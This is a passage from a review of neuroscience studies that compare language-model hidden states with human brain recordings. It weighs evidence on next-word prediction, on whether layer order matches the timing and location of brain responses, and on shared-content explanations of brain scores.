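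The difference could be partly because the two tasks cover different amounts of text. The brain regression uses four scans, or eight seconds of reading, while next-word prediction involves only one word. Proietti and colleagues found the same main patterns when they repeated the analysis with one and two scans, but even one scan covers four words. They suggest that the two tasks use different information from the same hidden states. A high brain score is therefore a poor measure of how closely the brain resembles a next-word predictor, though the brain may still predict words.

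The comparison also included Mamba, a state-space model, which has no attention step and carries a running summary of the text from one word to the next. Its reliance on context followed a similar overall pattern to that of the transformers. This makes it harder to argue that a transformer gets its brain score because the brain also does something like attention.

### How a later word can predict earlier activity

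Goldstein and colleagues found a signal before word onset that seems to avoid these problems, because it doesn't depend on ranking models. But researchers using regression could find such a signal even in a brain that never predicts.

Suppose that brain activity reflects only the current word, and that one feature of this word correlates with the activity at 0.2. Neighbouring words are related, so suppose the same feature of the next word correlates with that of the current word at 0.3. If the next word has no other connection with the activity, its feature will correlate with the activity at

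0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

before anyone has heard it. If the next word is highly predictable, its correlation with the current word may be 0.5 instead, and the early signal rises to 0.10. These invented numbers reproduce both of the usual signs of prediction, an early signal and a stronger one for predictable words.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether this happens with real speech. They first reproduced both signs in MEG recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Before word onset, scores were 17%, 25% and 46% higher for predictable words in the three people.

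They then repeated the analysis but replaced the brain recordings with things that can't predict. In one version, the regression used a word's embedding to predict the static embeddings of the words before it. In another, it predicted the sound of the speech before the word began, described by its loudness and the energy in eight frequency bands. A sound recording contains no expectations about the next word, yet both signs of prediction appeared.

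Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out such dependencies by removing repeated word pairs, but the early signal in the sound survived this too. Schönmann and colleagues next tried a stricter correction. For every word, they fitted a regression that predicted its embedding from that of the previous word, and subtracted the prediction. In the audiobook data, the results were:

| What the next word's embedding had to predict | Early signal? | Stronger for predictable words? |
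| --- | --- | --- |
| MEG recordings | Yes | Yes |
| Static embeddings of earlier words | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier sound | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings of earlier words, after the correction | No | No signal left to compare |
| Earlier sound, after the correction | Yes | Yes |

The correction fails for sound because it removes only what a linear regression can predict from the previous word's embedding. The corrected embedding still identifies the next word, and some sounds are more common before that word than before others. A new regression can learn this relationship from the recordings. Brain activity also responds to earlier words in ways their embeddings don't fully describe, so the correction could fail for the brain in the same way.

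A second MEG dataset, from 27 people who heard stories in computer-generated speech, supports this explanation. In this dataset, the early signal was no stronger for predictable words in either the brain recordings or the sound. If the brain's own predictions had produced the difference in the first dataset, there would be no obvious reason for it to appear only when the sound differed too. But the second dataset had far less data per person, which may have made the effect harder to detect.

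The problem also affects the original evidence. Schönmann and colleagues applied their tests to the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues used, and again found both signs in the embeddings and in the sound. Goldstein and colleagues had also trained a network to identify words from the brain activity that preceded them. The same objection applies to that result, because a network can learn which words usually follow the ones the brain is still processing.

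In the published reviews, one referee asked whether sensitivity to these dependencies is simply what prediction means. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a system can contain the dependencies without using them to generate an expectation, as a sound recording does. Another referee pointed out the result's main limit, which is that the study shows dependencies can produce the early signal, but not that they produce all of it. Schönmann and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the brain makes no predictions.

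Schönmann and colleagues propose that an early brain signal should count as evidence of prediction only if it exceeds the signal in something passive, such as the sound. Their MEG data didn't meet this standard. But noise lowers the brain's scores and hardly affects those of the sound, so a brain that did predict could still fail the test if the recordings were noisy. They suggest trying less noisy recordings, such as ECoG, or choosing words for which the dependencies can't produce an early signal.

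In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls this explanation the "mirage" pathway and contrasts it with real predictive coding. He argues that encoding methods are correlational and need to be paired with experiments that test causes.

### Does the early signal contain the coming word?

If the brain pre-activates "monkey" before hearing it, the early activity should resemble the activity that "monkey" causes afterwards. The analyses above can't show this because they fit a separate regression at each time point, which could use one pattern of brain activity before the word and an unrelated one after it.

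Another group tested the resemblance in the podcast recordings and the Sherlock Holmes data. To reduce the influence of earlier words, they removed the part of each embedding that was predictable from the eight previous words. The early signal remained. They then fitted a regression to brain activity about 300 milliseconds after word onset, where the match was strongest, and tested it on activity before onset. It worked only for a short time just before the word, which could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early signal. When they also removed the correlation between brain activity before and after onset, the regression no longer worked before onset, but the early signal remained.

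So most of the early signal doesn't look like an early version of the response to the word. The signal survived the first correction, but this is weak evidence for prediction because the sound of speech passed a similar test. The mismatch doesn't rule out prediction either. Even after a word begins, the brain's representation of it changes from moment to moment, so there may be no single pattern to activate in advance. The brain could also store an expectation in a different form from the word itself.

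In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) tested whether people predict much further ahead than the next word, using fMRI recordings from 304 people who listened to stories. They added the embeddings of seven upcoming words to GPT-2's hidden state for the current word and moved this window further into the future. The brain score improved most, by 23%, when the window covered the second to the eighth word ahead, which reaches about three seconds past the current word. The best distance was slightly longer in frontal areas than in temporal ones, as one would expect if higher areas predicted further ahead.

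Replacing the actual future words with words that GPT-2 generated gave a smaller but similar improvement. This fits with prediction, since the generated text is what a reader might expect. But that text depends only on the preceding words, and the added embeddings may describe the topic in a form that the regression can use more easily than GPT-2's current hidden state.

Caucheteux and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to predict its own hidden state for a word eight positions ahead. Brain scores in some frontal and parietal areas then rose by just over 2% on average. This may be because the brain makes such long-range predictions, or because the extra training led GPT-2 to keep more information about the topic. The second explanation would also fit feature discovery.

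Faster recordings don't show the same long-range effect. The group that compared activity before and after word onset also added future words to its analysis of MEG and ECoG recordings. Adding the next word improved the scores only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words came about 230 to 240 milliseconds apart, so the next word had usually started by then. Adding previous words helped from the start of the current word. fMRI may pick up slower expectations about the meaning of a passage that the faster methods miss, but it also blends several words together, which makes past, present and future words harder to separate.

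### What remains of human prediction

People can predict words when asked to, as the podcast volunteers did. A good deal of evidence suggests that they also use context to anticipate language without being asked. Many studies cited by Schönmann and colleagues found that reading times and brain responses vary with surprisal. But these effects appear after the word and may partly reflect the effort of fitting it into the sentence. Hale first proposed surprisal as a measure of that effort rather than of prediction.

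Experiments with designed sentences can look for a signal before a word appears while controlling what comes earlier. *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions* describes one in which Wang and colleagues used EEG, which records voltages on the scalp, to compare sentences that led people to expect a living thing with sentences that led them to expect an object. Before the expected word appeared, activity patterns were more alike between two sentences that led people to expect a living thing than between two that led them to expect an object. However, the one-second gap before the word may have encouraged people to guess deliberately.

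*Prediction During Within- and Cross-Language Phrase Comprehension* reports that Grisoni, Boux and Pulvermüller found a larger brain response in the 200 milliseconds before a noun when the sentence made that noun predictable. It also cites studies that found no reliable effect, and summarises the field as showing that people predict reliably when the context strongly favours one continuation. This is a weaker claim than that people predict every word, as a GPT-type model must.

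Some evidence suggests that human prediction works differently from a model's. Timkey (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 368 people reading difficult sentences. A classic example of such a sentence is "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers first take "raced" as the main verb and have to revise this at "fell". The study compared readers' eye movements with 409 kinds of surprisal estimate from language models. Surprisal accounted well for the early effects of the word that reveals the correct structure, but not for the extra rereading that followed. Noticing and repairing a mistake seems to require processing that next-word probabilities don't capture.

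Sentence structure may also affect when people predict. *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, a preprint, reports three MEG experiments that tested whether the brain's response to the surprisal of morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, changes with how they group into phrases. It treats prediction and grouping as interacting processes. In its announcement of the results, the Ernst Strüngmann Institute says that syntax limits when and how much the brain predicts (ESI, 2026). However, the experiments measured responses to morphemes that had already arrived, so those responses may also reflect the difficulty of fitting the morphemes into the phrase. If the institute's interpretation is right, people do predict, but less uniformly than a model trained to predict every token.

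The recent criticism therefore shows that neither a high brain score nor an early signal in natural speech is good evidence that the brain predicts the next word, though people may still do so. There is even less evidence that brains and language models share a learning objective. All these recordings come from people who already know the language, so even a clear case of pre-activation would show how they use language, not how they learned it.

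## Whether the steps come in the same order

Even if brains and language models don't share an objective, they might process language through the same steps in the same order. A transformer computes a word's hidden states one layer at a time, and the brain's response to a word develops over several hundred milliseconds. If early layers match early brain activity and deep layers match later activity, both may go through similar stages. That would be better evidence of shared computation than a high score for a model's best layer.

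The order might also appear across brain regions. Speech first reaches the cortex in the primary auditory area, and other regions then process it, so deeper layers might match regions further along this route. Studies of timing have mostly found the expected order, but a large study of regions found no consistent order.

### Deeper layers and later activity

Raugel and colleagues (2025) tested the timing in 22 language models in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*. That number and the full results used here come from the preprint; the conference abstract covers 17 models. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks during MEG.

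The researchers predicted each layer's hidden states from the MEG sensors, the reverse of the usual regression. They fitted a separate regression for each moment from 2.5 seconds before a word began to 3 seconds after, and noted when the layer's score peaked. They did this for nine layers of each model, spaced evenly from 10% to 90% of its depth. A model's "temporal score" is the correlation between its layers' depths and their peak times.

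When Raugel and colleagues averaged the peak times over nine models, the temporal score was 0.99. GPT2-XL had the lowest score of the nine, 0.85. Mamba, which has no attention step, also showed the order. With random weights, the models showed no such order and barely matched the brain.

The temporal score rose with both model size and context. In Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the same text in the same way, the score was 0.44 for the smallest model (14 million parameters), which was not significant, and 0.96 for the largest (12 billion). A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.19 without context and 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, though the gains slowed considerably after 50 words.

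The order doesn't seem to depend on how predictable the words are. The temporal score was 0.92 for the quarter of words that a larger Llama model predicted best and 0.83 for the quarter it predicted worst, and predictability had no significant effect on the timing. BERT and a related model, which use the context on both sides of a word, matched the brain about as well as the other models but showed no significant order. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share "a similar computational path".

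Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, found a similar order in the ECoG recordings from the group's earlier podcast experiment. They predicted the activity around each word from each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, and noted the delay at which each layer did best. The table gives the rank correlation between a layer's depth and this delay, for the words that GPT2-XL predicted correctly:

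| Region | Electrodes | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle of the superior temporal gyrus, near auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 |
| Front of the superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 |

Three of the four regions showed a clear order, and the exception was the one nearest the auditory cortex. The order also appeared with Llama 2 and for words that GPT2-XL failed to predict. The peaks were most spread out in the temporal pole, where the first layer matched best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after.

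A peak before the word begins is hard to explain as a stage in processing that word. Goldstein and colleagues say it may reflect either a prediction or leftover activity from earlier words, and that their data can't easily separate the two. Schönmann and colleagues found the same problem with early signals in general.

The correlations in both studies can make the order look more impressive than it is, because they measure how regular the delays are, not how large. If nine layers peaked at 400, 401, 402 milliseconds and so on up to 408, the temporal score would be 1. Neighbouring layers are also similar, since each adds to the hidden state it receives. Their peak times therefore tend to drift smoothly, and a smooth drift in the right direction gives a high correlation. This means that nine layers provide fewer than nine independent observations, and 48 layers fewer than 48. Goldstein and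 colleagues partly addressed this with a second analysis that allowed the timing to vary between patients and between electrodes, and deeper layers still peaked significantly later.

They also compared the layers with four sets of traditional linguistic features, for speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well than the layers did and showed no significant order. However, an order is hard to detect with only four levels, because a correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual threshold.

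### Deeper layers and higher regions

Mischler, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of layers in 12 language models of about the same size matched the order of locations in the brain, using electrodes inside the skulls of patients who heard 20 to 30 minutes of speech. In the models that did better on tests of comprehension and reasoning, the order of the layers corresponded more closely to the electrodes' distance from the primary auditory cortex. The correspondence was strongest when the models had a long context.

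Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study, reviewed this work in *Open reviews* (2024). He found the results compelling but questioned straight-line distance as a measure of how far along the route a region lies. For example, a large bundle of nerve fibres closely connects parts of the temporal and frontal lobes that are far apart. The main analysis also used activity from the same 100 milliseconds around the middle of each word at every electrode, although one would expect higher regions to respond later. Mischler and colleagues found the same result in an additional analysis that ordered the electrodes by response delay instead of distance. Nastase also doubted the correlations across layers and groups of electrodes, because the layers and groups are not independent samples.

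Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found no consistent progression in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used fMRI recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French). They divided each brain into 416 regions, 400 in the cortex and 16 beneath it, and averaged the signal within each region. Their main model was a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT. They tested each regression on a whole scanner run left out of the fit, so shuffled splits can't explain their results.

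For most pairs of layers, the brain scores didn't differ significantly in most regions. The best layer for each region didn't follow a consistent pattern either. Early layers scored best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in regions at the back of the brain for French. The layers' hidden states did differ, and they differed more the further apart the layers were. In the English data, GPT-2's brain scores varied just as little between layers. Scores for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, varied more in some areas but also showed no simple progression.

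Using context didn't consistently improve predictions of brain activity. Static embeddings from FastText did at least as well as BERT's last layer in all three languages. But with only about an hour and a half of recordings, this comparison somewhat favours FastText, because it uses 300 numbers per word and BERT uses 768. A fairer test compares BERT's last layer with the static embeddings BERT starts from, which have the same length. In the English data, the last layer predicted activity better. In 46 regions, it also explained activity that the static embeddings did not, and no region showed the reverse. Context therefore adds some information that the brain also carries, though this information wasn't concentrated in the higher regions where one would expect it.

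Yang and colleagues then asked whether prediction or compression could explain why some layers scored better than others. For prediction, they measured surprisal at every layer by applying BERT's final prediction step to that layer's hidden states. For compression, they estimated intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the hidden states in effect vary. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a hidden state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the estimate over n hidden states is roughly

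ID = n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

For points scattered along a line, the second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7% farther away, so the logarithms of the distance ratios are small and the estimated dimension is high.

Brain scores were highest in the middle layers. Surprisal fell steadily with depth and dropped sharply at the last layer, while intrinsic dimensionality peaked at the tenth layer. Neither curve followed the brain scores. The surprisal result is weak evidence about next-word prediction because BERT is trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Part of the sharp drop at the last layer may also come from how the researchers measured surprisal, since training fits the final prediction step to that layer.

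### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Several features of the study by Yang and colleagues could have hidden an order. They gave the models only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average, and Raugel and colleagues had found that the order in time depends on context. Their main model belongs to the BERT family, which showed no significant order in the MEG data either. The checks with GPT-2 and Mistral make the choice of main model less of a problem, but they covered only English and used the same short context.

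The scores were also very low, with an average correlation of at most 0.038 even in the best-predicted of the brain's large networks. This makes it hard for a difference between layers to reach significance. Averaging within regions can also hide differences. If half of a region matches early layers best and the other half matches late ones, the average may show no preference. And the story's grammar and plot are simple, so word meanings may account for most of what fMRI can detect.

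Some of the score may come from word rate. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which responds to sound. The regressions that Yang and colleagues describe used only the embeddings, without separate features for word rate or loudness. Every layer's hidden states carry information about how many words fall within a scan, so a score based on word rate would be similar at every layer.

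The results on timing and on regions may also be compatible. In the podcast recordings, the frontal region and the temporal pole each matched the whole range of layers, one after another, within about half a second. An fMRI scan blends the responses to several words, so it would mix these stages together, and each region would match every layer to some degree but none much better than the others. Goldstein and colleagues similarly suggest that the sequence may unfold over time within one area rather than from one area to the next. If so, a model's layers don't correspond to a chain of brain regions, and the lack of a progression across regions isn't evidence against an order in time.

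### What a matching order would prove

Even if better recordings confirmed the order in time, the language model and the brain could still be using different procedures that both start with the current word and gradually add context.

In a simplified example, each of four words, a, b, c and d, is a single number, and d is the current word. The four numbers are unrelated and have equal variance. A "look-back" procedure starts with d and adds the next earlier word at each step, so its successive states for the current word are d, c + d, b + c + d and a + b + c + d.

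At each step, a "relay" procedure updates every word's state by adding the state of the word just before it. In the sequence a, b, c, d, the state for d after one step is c + d, and the state for c is b + c. The second step adds these to give d the state b + 2c + d. The third step gives a + 3b + 3c + d, where b and c are each counted three times because they reach d by several paths.

If the look-back procedure is the model and the relay procedure is the brain, their states correlate as follows:

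| Model's state | Brain: d | Brain: c + d | Brain: b + 2c + d | Brain: a + 3b + 3c + d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | **1.00** | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| c + d | 0.71 | **1.00** | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| b + c + d | 0.58 | 0.82 | **0.94** | 0.90 |
| a + b + c + d | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 | **0.89** |

The first layer matches the brain best at the first moment, the second layer at the second moment, and so on. The temporal score is 1, although the procedures use different operations and don't reach the same final state. If the model received each word without context, its state would be d at every layer and there would be no order to find, much as Raugel and colleagues observed.

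Goldstein and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation of this kind. They created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending GPT2-XL's first and last layers in different proportions, and found that the real layers showed a significantly stronger order. But the invented model passes a similar test. Replacing its two middle layers with blends one-third and two-thirds of the way from the first layer to the last lowers the temporal score from 1 to 0.89. The control shows that the layers in between contain something a simple blend lacks, but not that the brain computes it in the same way.

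Transformers attend directly to earlier words, while Mamba keeps a running summary of them, and the steps in both follow the same order as brain activity. At least one of them must therefore match that order without combining words the way the brain does.

A matching order still excludes some possibilities, such as a brain that works out the context first and identifies the word last. It would be much more informative if researchers knew what each layer contributed. They could then check, for example, whether both systems find a verb's object before working out who a pronoun refers to. But Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that layers don't have fixed roles. The features a layer handles can change with the input and the length of the context.

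### What each attention head adds

We can get closer to the steps by comparing the brain with what each layer adds, instead of with the hidden state that has built up so far. With the cash registers, this would mean recording each amount added instead of the subtotal. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) did this for BERT in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, using fMRI recordings from 63 people who listened to stories.

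A transformer's attention step consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each word, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are three short lists of numbers. It multiplies the query of word i with the key of word j, number by number, and adds up the products to get a relevance score q_i · k_j. The head's output for word i is

z_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

where v_j is the value of word j, and the weight w_ij grows with the relevance score. The weights for each word add up to 1. In "hatch the secret plan", for example, a head that links verbs to their objects gives "hatch" a large weight when it processes "plan". Its output then carries the information that someone is hatching the plan, and not revising or abandoning it.

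Kumar and colleagues call the outputs of attention heads "transformations". Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between words, so everything a hidden state contains about context came through a transformation. They used a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and each head outputs 64 numbers per word. Their regressions controlled for phonemes, word rate and silence.

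Taken together, the transformations predicted brain activity about as well as the hidden states did, though the two were almost uncorrelated. But the transformations' scores changed about twice as much from one layer to the next (14.3 against 7.6 on the researchers' measure). Most of the cortex matched the hidden states of the last few layers best, so the hidden states showed no clear progression across regions, in line with what Yang and colleagues later found. The transformations did show a progression, with different parts of the cortex matching different layers best. Hidden states keep most of what earlier layers put into them, which may hide a progression that is visible in what each layer adds.

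Kumar and colleagues then measured how much weight the regression gave to each of the 144 heads for each brain region. Two underlying patterns accounted for 92% of the variation in these weights across the language regions. One pattern was related to the distance of the words a head draws on. Heads that draw on more distant words had more weight in the prefrontal cortex and the left anterior temporal lobe. When the researchers shuffled the regression weights among the heads of each layer, the share that two patterns could explain fell to 17%, so the result depends on how computation is divided among BERT's heads.

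Some heads also carry information about grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. In the angular gyrus and part of the frontal lobe, heads that carried more of this information tended to predict brain activity better. There was almost no such link in two regions in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, although the transformations predicted activity there too.

This is better evidence about computation than a score for hidden states, because it ties brain activity to particular additions. It still doesn't show that the brain computes those additions by matching queries with keys. A brain that found the object of a verb by applying grammatical rules could produce activity that correlates with a head's output. The link with look-back distance may also only mean that some brain regions combine information over longer stretches of speech, which they could do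 by many procedures. The transformations also change more slowly over time than the hidden states, which may make them easier to match to a slow fMRI signal.

### Comparing the rules of change

*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules that turn each state into the next, rather than what the states look like.

Let f be the rule that updates one system's state x, and g the rule that updates another's. The systems are conjugate if there is a reversible translation φ between their states such that

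g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

When two computations are conjugate, translating a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it first and then translating. In homomorphic encryption, for example, the ordinary calculation and the encrypted one are conjugate, with encryption as the translation φ, although their states look unrelated.

Finding such a translation for two complicated systems is hard, so DSA uses an approximation in three steps. First, it joins each state with several earlier ones into one long list, which helps to make up for parts of the system that nobody recorded. It then compresses these lists and fits a linear rule, a matrix A that predicts the next list v from the current one:

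v(t + 1) ≈ A v(t)

A linear rule can describe a nonlinear system quite well if the lists are rich enough. Finally, DSA compares the two matrices:

d = min over C: ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

Here C can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a system's state is two numbers, and at each step the first shrinks to 90% of its value and the second to 50%. A second system does the same with the two numbers swapped. Swapping them back is a reflection, so d between the two systems is 0. In a third system, both numbers shrink to 90%. No rotation or reflection can make this system match the first, and d between them is 0.4.

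Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on networks whose dynamics they knew. In one test, 240 recurrent networks of several designs had learned to remember the last signal on each of three channels. Comparing the shapes of their activity grouped the networks by design, while DSA correctly showed that their dynamics were nearly the same. In another test, three kinds of network accumulated evidence for a decision in different ways, and the researchers tuned the inputs so that the average activity looked identical. DSA still separated them almost perfectly, because random disturbances faded in one kind, persisted in another, and could grow in the third.

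No published study seems to use DSA to compare a language model with a brain. Ostrow and colleagues applied it only to artificial networks, though they say it would also work for transformers and that they plan to use it on experimental data. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) reduces the computation the method needs, which would help with large recordings, but again tests it on simulated systems and recurrent networks. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes another comparison based on conjugacy.

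Applying DSA to language would not be straightforward. It isn't obvious what should count as a time step in a transformer. If the steps are layers, the model applies different weights at each one, while DSA fits a single rule to all of them. If the steps are words, the rule stays the same, but much of the change in the state comes from the new word. Much of the change in a listener's brain also comes from the input, and DSA doesn't separate the effect of the input from the system's own dynamics. Two similar systems that receive different inputs may therefore look different, as *InputDSA* points out. Its newer method estimates the two effects separately before comparing them. Comparing a model that receives text with a person who hears speech would need such a correction even when the words are the same, because the voice, pauses and loudness also drive the brain.

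## The case that shared content explains the brain scores

Without such comparisons of dynamics, nearly all the evidence still consists of brain scores, and the simplest explanation for those scores is shared content. In its strongest form, this account holds that a brain score measures only how much of the information in a brain recording is also linearly readable from a model's hidden states. In Antonello and Huth's feature discovery account, this information overlaps because predicting words and understanding a story require many of the same features.

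If shared content explains the brain scores, changing the meaning of the sentences a model receives should lower its score more than changing their form. The layer that matches the brain best should be the one that holds the most information about the text, even if another layer predicts the next word better. The model should also match activity in brain regions that respond to a meaning in any form, including pictures.

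### Changing the sentences the model receives

In the most direct test, researchers altered the sentences they gave to GPT2-XL. They used the 2021 study's fMRI recordings of people reading short passages and fitted the regression to the model's hidden states for the original sentences. They then ran altered versions of the held-out sentences through the model and measured how well the new hidden states predicted the brain's responses to the originals.

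| What the model received | Brain score |
| --- | --- |
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| Related words moved far apart | 0.30 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random words, same sentence length | 0.03 |
| Random sentence | 0.01 |

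Word order mattered fairly little. Reversing every sentence lowered the score by 24%, while removing the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) lowered it by 83%. Removing function words such as "the" and "of" lowered it by only 20%. When the researchers replaced each sentence's nouns with the same number of random ones, the score was 0.04, so the original nouns' high score didn't come from how many there were.

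A regression fitted only to normal sentences might fail on altered ones just because they are unfamiliar, so the group also fitted the regression to altered sentences. They found broadly the same pattern, except that lists of random words now predicted brain activity surprisingly well if the model also received the altered versions of the earlier sentences in the passage.

The likely cause is the shuffled split, which the group took from the 2021 study. When the group held out whole passages instead, the random lists no longer predicted brain activity, and the score for the original sentences fell from 0.35 to about 0.10. The shuffled split may also exaggerate the importance of content words. A word like "honey" reveals which passage a test sentence came from, so the regression can use any brain activity that lasted throughout that passage, whereas word order gives no such clue. The contrast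 between words and word order would be more convincing if it came from a test on whole held-out passages.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how the brain uses word order, because the people read only the intact sentences. It shows which information in GPT2-XL the regression relies on. In an earlier fMRI study, people read scrambled sentences, and their language network responded as strongly as it did to normal ones, as long as nearby words still fitted together. GPT2-XL's score was about the same whether or not nearby words fitted together. The group suggests that the model may partly reconstruct the original sentence from its words.

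Readers can work out the meaning of most of these sentences from the words alone. For example, "beekeeper", "collected" and "honey" can be sensibly combined in only one way. The result might be different for sentences such as "the nurse thanked the doctor", where only word order shows who thanked whom.

### Why the middle layers match best

In most language models, a middle layer has the highest brain score, although the last layer best predicts the next word. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, proposed that the middle layers score highest because they hold the richest description of the text, as measured by intrinsic dimensionality.

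A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimensionality is 2. A model's hidden states can likewise lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than each state has numbers. Researchers estimate this dimensionality from the distances between each point and its neighbours.

The estimate that Yang, He and colleagues used for BERT compares only the two nearest neighbours of each point, which makes it sensitive to noise. Cheng and Antonello used a more general method called GRIDE. For each hidden state, it takes the distances to the k-th and 2k-th nearest neighbours and computes their ratio μ. If the points are spread evenly around that hidden state, the ratio follows the distribution

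f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B(k, k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The estimate is the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. With k = 1, this is the same as the two-neighbour formula. If k is too small, the method picks up noise, and if it is too large, the curve of the surface distorts the result. The researchers therefore try many values and choose one in a range where the estimate hardly changes.

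Cheng and Antonello applied this to the hidden states for 10,000 random 20-word snippets of ordinary text, not the stories people heard in the scanner, so the results describe each layer's general role rather than its response to those stories. They compared the results with brain scores for the three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, the brain score peaked at layer 17, where the layers began to get much better at predicting the next word. They concluded that a model first builds an abstract description of the text and then narrows it to a prediction, and that the brain resembles the first phase.

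Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested this on six language models, three speech models and the ECoG podcast recordings as well. If next-word prediction explained the brain scores, a layer's surprisal should have a correlation near −1 with its score. The rank correlations across the layers of the six language models were:

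| Property of the layer | fMRI score | ECoG score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Surprisal | −0.63 | −0.31 |

The layer with the highest dimensionality was usually the best-matching layer or next to it. It was also close to the layer where a simple readout best recovered a sentence's more abstract properties, such as those related to meaning. Surface properties were harder to recover in deeper layers. For the speech models, the link between dimensionality and brain scores was weaker (0.40 for fMRI and 0.29 for ECoG).

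The link between dimensionality and fMRI scores develops during training. Cheng and colleagues examined a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters at eight stages and found that the two rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Dimensionality peaked at a different layer early in training, but by the end it peaked at layer 13, which also had the highest fMRI score. A layer's position therefore can't explain the link by itself.

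High dimensionality alone doesn't produce a good brain score either. Cheng and colleagues gave every word a random list of numbers, then transformed these lists into features of increasing dimensionality. The brain scores of these features levelled off at about 0.04, while trained layers with lower dimensionality scored above 0.1. They conclude that high dimensionality is a side effect of learning rich features, some of which the brain also has.

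They also tuned WavLM, a model trained on speech recordings, to predict fMRI responses. This raised its dimensionality and the amount of information about meaning in its hidden states. The result is weaker support than it seems for the hypothesis that abstract content makes a model brain-like, because it shows only that making a model more brain-like can add abstract content. Also, the brain score of this version of WavLM had depended mostly on the sound of speech before tuning, so information about meaning could improve it more than it could improve a text model's score.

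Another limitation is that intrinsic dimensionality measures only how many things vary in a layer, not what they are. The link to meaning comes from the separate readout tests. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Yang, He and colleagues found that BERT's dimensionality peaked later than its brain scores, though those scores were very low. Overall, the results still fit well with feature discovery.

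### Which directions carry the score

If models and brains share content, we should be able to identify it. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) first asked how much of a hidden state the regression needs. They used two sets of recordings from electrodes inside the skull, one from people listening to the podcast and one from people watching the film *Cars 2*, along with fMRI recordings of people listening to stories.

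Their method starts with a ridge regression. Let X hold the hidden states, W the fitted weights and Ŷ = XW the predicted responses at all recording sites. The researchers find the k patterns across sites, V_k, that account for as much of these predictions as possible. The product WV_k gives the k directions in the hidden states that produce those patterns. They fit a new regression using only these k directions and test it on held-out data. If the responses at 50 electrodes all depended on only two properties of a word, such as its rarity and concreteness, two directions would be enough, even if the hidden state had thousands of numbers.

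In real recordings, 1% to 3% of the dimensions recovered essentially the whole brain score. In the podcast data, this took about 20 directions on average. The directions Paris and Finn found in one group of people also worked well for someone outside the group, and less well for other datasets, so they aren't specific to individual brains.

These directions are not the ones in which the hidden states vary most, since choosing directions by variance required hundreds of them to reach the same score. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that the size of a signal in their trained networks was a poor guide to its importance. Because the shared directions are so few, most of what a language model represents contributes nothing to its brain score. There may be so few because the recordings are too coarse to contain much signal, or because the hidden states lack part of the signal that the recordings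 do contain. Paris and Finn say they can't tell which from their analysis. The small number isn't in itself a sign of learned content, because their comparison included a GPT-2 model with random weights.

Some of the content in these directions is not meaning. A word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word stood out in all three datasets, while concreteness stood out only in fMRI. The directions also carried information about the speech's loudness, though the models had received only a transcript. Loudness must correlate with something in the text, which the regression picked up because the brain responds to loudness. The same could be true of any other property found this way.

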